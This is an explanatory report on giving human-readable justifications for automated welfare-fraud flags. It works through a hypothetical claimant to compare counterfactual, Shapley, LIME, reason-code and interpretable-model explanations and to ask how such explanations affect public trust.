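# Human-Readable Justification of Automated Oversight Decisions and Public Trust

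## Automated oversight decisions and the argument for explaining them

Public authorities use automated systems to help decide whom to check. Tax offices use them to pick returns for audit, and welfare agencies to pick benefit claims for fraud investigation. An authority makes an automated oversight decision when it uses such a system, alone or as an aid, to check, score, flag or sanction someone. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems into five types, ranging from hand-written rules, long familiar in benefit administration, to models that learn patterns from past cases, and then to general-purpose systems and agents. Many laws and official guidelines ask authorities to give reasons for automated oversight decisions in a form that an ordinary person can read, partly in the hope that the reasons will earn the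 public's trust.

### A flagged claim

In a hypothetical case, Ms A receives a benefit whose amount depends on her income. The benefit office writes to tell her that it is investigating her claim for possible fraud because a system flagged it, and that she has fourteen days to send bank statements.

The letter follows several steps. The office holds data about Ms A: the earnings she declared, the earnings her employer reported to the tax authority, her past addresses, and the dates she reported changes. Once a month, a program combines some of these data into a score that should rise with the chance that a claim contains fraud or a serious error. Managers have set a threshold, and every claim that scores above it goes onto a list of flagged claims. The threshold may depend on how many investigations the staff can manage, which has nothing to do with Ms A. The caseworker who handles her file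 then sees the flag and can open an investigation or drop the matter. In this case, the caseworker opens one and sends the standard letter.

A mistake can occur at any step. For example, Ms A's employer might report one month's wages twice. The records would then show her earning more than she declared, her score would go up, and the error would end up in the letter unless somebody compared the figures with her payslips.

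Ms A is the person best placed to do that, but only if she knows which facts about her counted and what she could send in to settle the matter. The caseworker has to decide whether to act on the flag, and a score alone gives little basis for that decision. It would help to know which entries raised the score, whether they have any bearing on fraud in this file, and how often similar flags have led to nothing. Most members of the public will never see Ms A's file, and for the sake of her privacy they should not. Their interest is in what the rule counts, whom it flags more often than others, how many investigations find nothing, and which official answers for it. Rystrøm and colleagues separate these demands in their list of public values, which has distinct items for openness of the decision logic to public scrutiny, reasons for the people affected, and a responsible actor who can answer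 for the result. Meeting one demand does not meet the rest, because a published rule does little for Ms A if she cannot tell how it applied to her, and a private letter to her does not inform the public.

### Explanation and justification

If Ms A asked for reasons, she could get an explanation, which describes what caused the system to produce its output, or a justification, which describes why the decision is right under the rules that govern it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records decision-makers should keep, treats these as the how and the why of a decision, following Henin and Le Métayer, and Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026).

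Suppose the office told Ms A that her score crossed the threshold mainly because she had moved house three times in two years. If that is true, it explains her score but does not justify the decision, since no rule of the benefit treats moving house as a sign of fraud. Suppose instead the office wrote that the law lets it investigate any claim where declared and reported earnings differ, and that hers differ. That is a justification, and perhaps a good one. But if the program gives the earnings gap hardly any weight and the house moves a lot, Ms A still does not know why her claim was selected when thousands of others with a similar gap were not.

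Being completely open about a rule does not make it fair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that denies benefits to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months without a break. Anyone can read the rule and see how it led to a refusal, but it may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the same split in older philosophical terms, distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right or permissible. Their example is John, who gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the transfusion service will test him. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Stanford Rewired's *Here’s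 How to Build Trust in Algorithms* recounts a related view from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, using the case of Eric Loomis, who received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin after a risk-scoring program rated him likely to reoffend. Pointing to his criminal record might explain the rating, but on Vredenburgh's account a satisfactory answer must also claim that a criminal record is a suitable indicator of reoffending, which others can then dispute. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people in Ms A's position need access to a decision's rationale to contest it, and that openness about the system is not enough.

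### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. Ms A trusts the decision if she is willing to accept it as right without checking it herself. Trustworthiness is a property of the thing she trusts. A flag is trustworthy to the extent that the office has its facts right, applies a defensible rule and catches its own errors. Trust often doesn't match trustworthiness. A claimant can trust a careless office, or distrust a careful one because of something she read about a different agency. Trust is deserved when it tracks trustworthiness, so that people trust sound decisions more than unsound ones.

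It also matters whether people are trusting a particular flag, the system that produces it, or the institution that runs the system. Ms A may think this flag is a mistake and still trust the office to sort it out. A caseworker who has seen one flag after another prove unfounded may distrust the system but keep full confidence in the institution. Most members of the public know about neither the flag nor the program, so any trust they have is in the institution. Babic and colleagues think that trust in institutions usually matters most. People take paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials, regulators and doctors behind it. If the public came to believe that the American drug regulator had no interest in patient safety, its approval would no longer reassure them. A letter of reasons can also move these kinds of trust in opposite directions.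 If the office admits that its ground for suspicion is weak, Ms A might trust the flag less and the office more.

The expectation that reasons build trust comes largely from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, apart from whether the decision favours them. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, cite Thibaut and Walker (1975), Lind and Tyler (1988) and Tyler's later studies for the view that people care about procedures as well as outcomes, and that fair procedures promote compliance and cooperation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws from Tyler the finding most relevant to Ms A, that people accept decisions more willingly, even adverse ones, when the authority gives an understandable explanation that signals neutrality, respect and a chance to be heard. Abiri therefore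 recommends short, plain-language letters of reasons for decisions with significant consequences, and a predictable way to have those decisions reconsidered.

This is a serious basis for the hope, but only for part of it. Much of the classic research concerned police officers and judges, and whether its findings carry over to a program's score has to be tested separately. Acceptance also does not show that a decision is sound. Abiri defines legitimacy as the belief, among those subject to power, that someone exercises it rightfully, and insists that a system can perform well without legitimacy. A system can also have legitimacy and perform badly. Ms A might find the letter courteous and clear, conclude that the office has treated her fairly, and accept an investigation that rests on a payroll error.

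### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for giving reasons in order to earn trust looks like this:

1. The people who read the justification can understand it.
2. It gives the real reasons for the decision.
3. It lets them find mistakes and challenge them.
4. Their trust rises in response.
5. Their trust rises more for sound decisions than for unsound ones.

An authority that only wants trust needs only premise 4. A warm but empty letter would be enough if it made claimants more accepting. Deserved trust needs all five premises. Premise 5 describes the result, and the first three describe how reasons could bring it about. Readers who cannot follow a justification cannot tell whether it is good. If they can follow it but it is false, they will be judging something other than the actual decision. Even a clear and true account may not be enough for them to judge the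 decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is turned down for insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the reasons but cannot verify the data behind them, test whether a change would alter the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

Invented figures show how far premise 4 can diverge from premise 5. An office flags 100 claims, of which 40 deserve investigation and 60 do not. When it sends no reasons, half the people in each group accept the decision, 20 with a sound flag and 30 with an unsound one. Adding a friendly standard paragraph raises acceptance to 70 per cent in both groups, or 28 and 42 people. Trust has risen from 50 people to 70, but 12 of the additional 20 are accepting a mistaken flag. A letter that instead sets out the facts behind the decision raises acceptance to 90 per cent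 among people with a sound flag and lowers it to 40 per cent among the others, who can now see what went wrong. That makes 36 and 24, or 60 in all. An office that judged its letters by total acceptance would choose the friendly paragraph.

An honest explanation will sometimes reduce trust, and it should. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less. In contrast, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites earlier research in which explanations increased users' confidence in a system's outputs without making their judgements more accurate.

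### Do the real reasons matter?

Philosophers are most willing to drop Premise 2, and Babic and colleagues would do without it. They think the common techniques for explaining a complex model after the fact produce a rationalisation of the result, so an authority cannot deliver the real causes of a decision, even if it promises them, but it can deliver a justification. They compare this to an appeals judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what really moved that judge. They argue that a reliable system deserves trust if people can justify its decisions, even if nobody can explain the system.

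The comparison is weaker for an oversight decision than for the organ queues that Babic and colleagues mostly have in mind. In a queue, the main thing to justify is the pattern of who gets what. Ms A is herself under suspicion, and what she can do about it depends on what triggered it. If the letter cites the earnings gap but her house moves drove the score, she can clear up the earnings completely and still be back on the list next month. She also has only one page to work from, whereas the appeals judge has a trial record. Babic and colleagues warn that people grow disillusioned with a decision-making system when an explanation later turns out to be unfaithful, so even someone who cares only about keeping trust has a reason to care about premise 2.

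Another challenge to premise 2 comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), who argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated systems to a standard that human officials do not meet. An official can state reasons on request without revealing the mental process that led to the decision, much of which may rely on hunches and first impressions. To show that this applies to judges too, they cite a review of psychological and legal research which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and they note that appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Their example of the double standard is a British parliamentary committee which held in 2018 that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions,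 even if this delays its use.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a system's internal workings. When people explain their actions, they name the considerations that counted most and don't describe what happened in their brains. A system's operators should explain its decisions at the same level of detail, for instance by showing which factors raised or lowered a score, or what would have had to be different for the result to change. How much transparency to require should depend on the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a system makes it.

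That principle sets a strict standard for the benefit office. Zerilli and colleagues consider parole decisions, social work and community services sensitive enough for their strictest form of auditing. A fraud investigation that could cost someone her income surely belongs in the same category.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises: that opaque systems are at least as transparent as human deciders, and that if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise, and the benefit office illustrates a possible reason. The office chose its program, but nobody designed the caseworker's mind or can swap it for a more legible one. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control how opaque their algorithm is when they select it, that the difference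 in performance between opaque and explainable models is often small, and that opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, which gives an office an interest in claiming that opacity is technically necessary.

A program can also be inspected in ways that a person cannot. Claimants or their lawyers can sometimes cross-examine an official, whereas a program, as Stewart notes, gives no testimony. But an investigator with access to the program can change one input, run it again and see whether the score still crosses the threshold. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms have greater potential for transparency than people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) now argues this for risk scores in criminal justice, provided the scores are simple, public formulas. Such formulas give identical cases the same score, while the judge's own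 reasoning stays hidden.

Stewart also argues that one program repeats the same decision across thousands of cases, but this is a weaker argument for a special standard. Zerilli and colleagues had already answered that a supreme court's rulings also bind everyone in similar circumstances, and that wide reach raises the stakes for humans and machines alike. They are probably right, though their principle also means that a program that screens every claim in a country will face a very demanding standard.

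The reply seems strong enough to keep premise 2 in the argument. The objection still shows that the fair comparison for Ms A's letter is the one an official would have written without any program, which might not have given the real reasons either. In her case, a program put her claim on the list and a caseworker decided to pursue it, so the office can give her the real reasons only by explaining what both did.

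## How an explanation is produced from a scoring model

Several methods exist for extracting reasons from a scoring program, and they can produce different reasons for the same score. For example, suppose the benefit office's program starts every claim at 20 points. It adds 15 points for each change of address in the past two years, 25 if the claimant's declared earnings differ from the employer's report, and 10 for each missed appointment. Claims with 70 points or more are listed for investigation. Ms A has moved twice in the past two years, her declared earnings differ from her employer's report, and she has missed no appointments, so she scores 20 + 30 + 25 + 0 = 75.

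Real rules have more inputs but can have much the same form. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* examines three models that France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has used since 2010 to decide whom to check. All three are logistic regressions. Like Ms A's rule, they add up weighted inputs, but they then convert the total into a probability.

### Searching for the smallest change

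A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the task of finding one into a search that a computer can run. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call counterfactuals the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them. The search solves this problem:

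min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, which for Ms A are two moves, one disagreement and no missed appointments. The symbol x′ stands for an altered version of those data, f(x′) is the program's output for that version, and y′ is the target output. The squared bracket measures how far the output is from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets how much weight the first distance gets relative to the second, and the computer raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The search changes only the person's data, not the program.

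The office only has to find changes that would bring Ms A's score below 70, and the rule is small enough to try them by hand. She would score 60 with one fewer address change, or 50 if her income records agreed. She has no missed appointments to remove. This gives two true counterfactual explanations, each changing a single entry. Either change would have been enough, so neither was necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one type of sufficient reason.

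Which of the two changes is smaller depends on the distance d. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by the typical spread of that input:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each input k, MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the middle value when claimants are ranked by how far they lie from the median claimant. This distance tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the resulting sentence short. But if only one claimant in five has income records that disagree, as Ms A's do, the median deviation for that input is zero, and the distance can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. The office would have to pick another scale. If it used the standard deviation, about 0.4 for the records and, say, 0.8 for moves, the change in the records would count as 2.5 units and the change in moves as 1.25, so the search would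 return the house move. If it measured distance by the effort a claimant needs to make the change, the search would return the records, because Ms A can send in payslips but cannot undo a move.

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then searched for the change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance score of 39. With an unscaled distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and left the entrance score almost unchanged. With the scaled distance, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the entrance score to 34. For another student, the unscaled search produced a negative grade average.

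So the mathematics does not determine what the office should tell Ms A. If the office cites the income records, she can look for her payslips, but she will not learn that it counts moving house against people. If it cites the move, she might want to dispute that, but she may never send in the payslips that would clear up her earnings. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this kind of partial disclosure gives the decision-maker a new power over the person, which it can use in its own interest. They also warn that searching for the easiest change can hide that a decision depends on things nobody can change, such as race, and leave people believing that they controlled the outcome.

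For some Black students, the search on the law-school network returned counterfactuals in which they would have had an average prediction if they had a given entrance score and were also white. This revealed that the network's output depended on race, even though the counterfactuals for some white students changed only the entrance score. Wachter and colleagues point out that when a counterfactual leaves an attribute unchanged, that is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

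They recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which would be an easy improvement for Ms A. But if the office gave her both counterfactuals with their scores, she could work out that a move adds 15 points and a disagreement 25, which is most of the rule. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist this kind of disclosure because they want to protect their models. A public office has no product to protect, though it may worry about claimants who adjust their data to stay under the threshold.

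People may also treat a counterfactual as advice, and it is often poor advice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan, takes a better-paid job, and is refused again because the model also counts length of employment. Ms A's score could also change without any effort on her part. Her older move will drop out of the two-year window, and her score will then fall to 60 if nothing else changes, but the office may have revised its rule by then. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the stated result even if the model has since changed.

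### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. The best-known method takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where it serves to share out a joint gain among players who contributed unequally. The share of input i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that does not include i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the expected score for Ms A when only the entries in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when entry i also becomes known. The sum over every group S is the average change that entry i makes to the expected score across all possible orders of reading the file.

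The explanation starts from the average claimant. Suppose claimants have on average 0.4 address changes, 0.2 disagreements in their records and 0.5 missed appointments. Their average score is 20 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 36, which is the best guess for Ms A before anyone opens her file. She moved twice, which raises the guess by 15 × (2 − 0.4) = 24, to 60. Her records contain one disagreement, which adds 25 × (1 − 0.2) = 20 and brings it to 80. She missed no appointments, which subtracts 10 × 0.5 = 5 and gives her actual score of 75.

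The order makes no difference in this rule, because each entry adds its points regardless of the others, but it does matter in many programs. Suppose the office added another 12 points for claimants who have moved and also have disagreeing records, and compared Ms A with someone who has not moved and whose records agree. Whichever of the two entries came later would then add the extra 12 points. Averaging over all orders gives each entry 6 of those points.

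*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used version of this method. It showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide up a score that meets three conditions. The parts must add up to the program's output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the program changes so that the input contributes more. For a rule that just adds up points, the formula reduces to the shortcut used above, which multiplies the weight by the difference between the person's value and the average.

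That proof gives the method a firmer basis than most, but it applies only after someone has chosen what to compare the person with. Suppose the office compares Ms A with claimants who scored 65 and just missed the list. Suppose also that four-fifths of them moved three times and have no disagreeing records or missed appointments, while the rest never moved but have disagreeing records and two missed appointments each. They average 2.4 moves, 0.2 disagreements and 0.4 missed appointments.

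| Comparison group | Average score of the group | Ms A's address changes | Ms A's income records | Ms A's appointments | Ms A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 36 | +24 | +20 | −5 | 75 |
| Claimants who scored 65 | 65 | −6 | +20 | −4 | 75 |

Both rows are correct. Her moves are the main reason for her score when she is compared with all claimants, but they count in her favour when she is compared with people who only just avoided investigation.

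Entries that tend to go together cause another difficulty. People who move a lot may also have disagreeing records more often, perhaps because letters and data go astray. If half of all claimants with two moves had such records, learning about Ms A's moves would raise the guess from 36 to 67.5, because the guess would now include an even chance that her records disagree. A calculation that takes the moves first would give them 31.5 points and the records only 12.5. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut avoids this by assuming that inputs are unrelated. This keeps the numbers close to what the program does with each entry, but it also means imagining combinations of entries that hardly any claimant has.

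The full calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs form 8 possible groups, while the 17 inputs in the model that CNAF (2025) discussed with its ethics committee form 131,072. For complicated programs, analysts therefore estimate the values from samples, which adds some error.

### Approximating the program around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, starts from the idea that a complicated program may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, create many slightly altered copies of the case and run the program on each. They give copies that resemble the original more weight, and then fit a short formula to the results. In symbols, the explanation is the formula g that minimises

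L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the program and πₓ is the weight that each copy gets for its closeness to the person x. L is the amount by which g departs from f on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for length. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of a few inputs for g, with a cap on how many it may contain.

Fitting a formula is almost pointless for Ms A's rule, because her score is already a weighted sum. With enough copies and no cap on its length, the fitted formula would recover the weights of 15, 25 and 10. Suppose instead that the office counted only the first two moves. A claimant otherwise like Ms A but with one move would score 15 points less than she does, and one with three moves would score the same as she does. A straight line through these three cases, weighted equally, gives 7.5 points per move. If the neighbourhood also includes claimants with no moves,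 the line gives 10.5. Neither figure appears in the rule, and they differ only because of the choice of neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no simple formula may faithfully explain a program that is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the reader the result, which an office could do in one line of a letter. Because the copies are random, two runs can also produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME and concludes that users should not overlook them.

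*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. LIME scored 1 for stability, 2 for naming only inputs that really influenced the output, and 1 for resistance to manipulation. SHAP scored 4, 5 and 4 on the same properties, provided that the analyst computes it exactly. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scored 5 for naming only real influences but 1 for stability. The ratings are judgements based on a reading of the literature, and Sovrano and colleagues consider them meaningful only for comparing the ten methods.

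LIME can still reveal faults in a program. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94 per cent accuracy on its test cases. The explanations showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. An office could use LIME to find the same kind of fault in its own program, even if the method is too unsteady to supply the one reason the office gives a claimant.

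### Standard reason codes

American lenders have given reasons for automated decisions for decades. US credit law requires them to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, which they usually pick from a list of stock phrases, or reason codes, such as "length of employment". CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

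A lender may select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum. The table above shows both comparisons for Ms A. The benefit office would list "address changes" and "income records" if it compared her with all claimants, but "income records" alone if it compared her with claimants who only just stayed off the list. The rule against omitting a principal reason therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because the lender's choice of method helps determine which reasons are principal. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether firms use either method.

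They still see a case for reason codes. A counterfactual shows someone how to get a different result, but it can leave out a serious mark against them because a smaller one was easier to fix. A list of principal reasons is closer to a rationale for the decision, so it is more useful to someone who wants to know what the lender held against them.

The American rules also cover decisions made partly by a program and partly by a person, as in a case like Ms A's. If an application falls into a grey band and an employee then reviews and rejects it, the CFPB requires reasons from both the score and the employee's assessment. A benefit office that followed this practice would give Ms A both sets of reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's April 2026 amendments, lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons.

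### Using a model that people can read

Counterfactuals, SHAP and LIME are all attempts to explain a program that nobody can simply read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that authorities should not use such programs for high-stakes decisions in the first place. They should use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow. Ms A's rule is an example of what Rudin calls a scoring system, a short sum with whole-number points. Experts have written such rules by hand for about a century, but a computer can also derive them from data by looking for the model that minimises

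share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

where the size might be the number of terms. If λ is 0.01, the computer includes an extra term only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin's first argument is that a simple explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the program in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the program's outputs while naming inputs that the program never uses. Rudin believes this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores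 that included race and concluded that the scores depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a program that used only those two could have produced the same pattern. Similarly, an analyst in a benefit office could find that being a single parent "explains" high scores in a program that has no data on family status.

Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful data such as an office holds, so a simple model may not catch fewer fraudsters. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods Rudin's team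 tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data. Reading Ms A's rule could help in the same way, because an analyst who sees 25 points for disagreeing records has a reason to check how many disagreements come from employers who reported wages twice.

Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

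Rudin also offers a theory of why accurate simple models should be common. Limited data usually allow many different models to predict about equally well. She calls the collection of these models a Rashomon set, and conjectures that a large enough set probably includes a simple model. For the same reason, another rule about as accurate as the benefit office's might ignore house moves, and with the other points unchanged Ms A would score 45 under it. The moves would still be a real cause of her flag, but only because the office chose one of several good rules, so it should also explain that choice to her.

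It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to benefit fraud. Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a black box, but her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and credit. An office could find out by testing black-box and interpretable models on its own past cases. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems hard for a public authority to refuse.

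Interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and many organisations lack the staff, but Rudin thinks the extra effort is small compared with the harm of a flawed decision. Companies also cannot easily charge for a three-line rule, which she regards as a real obstacle that only policy can remove. Others object that a black box finds patterns no person would have noticed. Rudin replies that if a pattern matters for accuracy, a well-built interpretable model can probably use it too.

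Her answer on gaming is less convincing for fraud control. She argues that people can game a score only if it is badly designed, because raising a well-designed credit score should require becoming a better borrower. But claimants who learn that address changes count against them can stop reporting the changes, which makes the office's records less accurate without making anyone more honest. This risk is a better reason to withhold some details from the public, or to stop using entries that are so easy to hide, than to use a program that the office's own staff cannot read.

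People affected by a simple model may also be unable to see or understand it. Rudin distinguishes programs that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely secret, and suspects that COMPAS is merely secret. CNAF's scoring was secret for years. Lighthouse Reports describes how, when the newspaper *Le Monde* asked for the code in 2023, the fund released a version of its current model in which most inputs had names like "variable_1". Even a published model may be too long to follow, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds of inputs. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, counts logistic regression as interpretable but adds that understanding it takes some expertise.

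For longer models, Rudin suggests writing the rule as a list of alternative conditions, each sufficient by itself. The list may run to hundreds of lines, but each person needs only the line that applied to them. Ms A's line would be "two or more address changes and disagreeing income records", because anyone who has both gets a score of at least 75. This line names both of her entries, shows that both were needed, and doesn't use a comparison group or a measure of distance.

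Readability also does not settle whether a model is fair. In January 2026 CNAF introduced a new model, which it said used an explainable method and excluded the most sensitive or contestable inputs. It also published the source code, the first time it had done so for a model in current use. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, welcomes the publication but still calls the scoring discriminatory. The group, one of the organisations challenging CNAF before France's highest administrative court, reports that the French ombudsperson confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the court, though that opinion came before the new model. A CNAF working group (2025) had also discussed why some groups, such as single-parent families, appear too often among the high scores. Because the code is public, outsiders can now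 argue about particular inputs and weights.

### From output to letter

The office has to turn these outputs into sentences before it can use any of them. The sentences below are all true of Ms A under the invented rule, but none explains why moving house should count as a sign of fraud, how often similar flags have led to nothing, or why the caseworker decided to act on this one. Górski argues that a right to an explanation should also include a legal justification. The table lists what else each sentence leaves out.

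| Method | Sentence in the letter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, income records | "If your declared and reported earnings had agreed, our system would not have flagged your claim." | That her moves counted at all; which of the two earnings figures is wrong |
| Counterfactual, address changes | "If you had moved once in the past two years instead of twice, our system would not have flagged your claim." | The earnings gap, which she could clear up with payslips; that the older move will soon stop counting |
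| Shapley values | "Compared with the average claimant, your moves added 24 points, your income records added 20, and your appointment record took off 5." | The threshold; what change would have been enough; that another comparison group would give other numbers |
| LIME | "For claims like yours, each move adds about 15 points and disagreeing income records add about 25." | Which claims count as similar; how well the approximation fits; how many points she has |
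| Reason codes | "Principal reasons: address changes, income records." | Whether she moved too often or too seldom; how much each reason weighed; how the office selected them |
| Condition that applied | "We list every claim with two or more address changes and disagreeing income records, and yours has both." | The points; the other combinations that put people on the list |
| Full rule | "Every claim starts at 20 points. We add 15 for each move in two years, 25 if income records disagree and 10 for each missed appointment, and we list claims with 70 or more. You have 75." | Where the points and the threshold come from; whether the entries about her are correct |

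## What makes a justification understandable to caseworkers and the public

Ms A could read every sentence in the table above without trouble and still not know what to do about her flag. Premise 1 of the argument, that the people who read a justification can understand it, therefore needs a stricter standard than readable prose. A better standard is what readers can do once they have finished reading:

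1. They can predict what the system would do with a different claim.
2. They notice if the system has used a wrong fact.
3. They can name a next step that would help.

Ms A would pass the prediction test if she could work out that a neighbour with one recent move and income records that disagreed would stay off the list. She would pass the error test if she saw that the office had counted one month's wages twice, and the next-step test if she then sent the right payslip. Someone can easily pass one test and fail another. Ms A could use the full rule to calculate anyone's score, but the rule contains no wages, so it would not help her find the double-counted wages. The office's original letter gave her a next step, sending bank statements, but no way to predict a result or spot a mistake.

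### The feeling of having understood

People can be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them nothing. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing their Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice cases, one group received an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received a placebo explanation, which was worded like a reason but added no information, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. A third group received no explanation. All three groups then worked through ten more cases without help.

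In those cases the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the placebo group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. Yet participants were equally satisfied with the computer assistant whether its explanations were informative or empty. The gain in accuracy was modest. Compared with no explanation, it was statistically clear in participants' bonuses but not in the size of their errors. Self-reports had some value, since people who thought the practice had prepared them well tended to do better. But an office that asked claimants only whether they were satisfied with its letters could easily fail to notice that the explanations were empty.

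For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, each about either a program that predicts the job prospects of Austrian job-seekers or a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Before asking any questions, only four participants said they did not understand the system well. One retired participant who claimed to understand it cited media coverage of AI. After up to half an hour of questions and answers, four participants rated their understanding higher than before and six rated it lower. Some of the six had probably made progress, as one said the conversation had revealed how little they understood.

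### What people look for in an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other in everyday life. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Ms A may wonder why the office is checking her claim and not her neighbour's, or why it is checking her this year when it didn't last year, and the two questions have different answers. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that this makes explaining easier, because it is enough to give the difference between the two cases instead of listing every cause. The office can also use this to choose among the comparison groups that changed Ms A's Shapley values in the previous section, since the right group is the one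 she has in mind.

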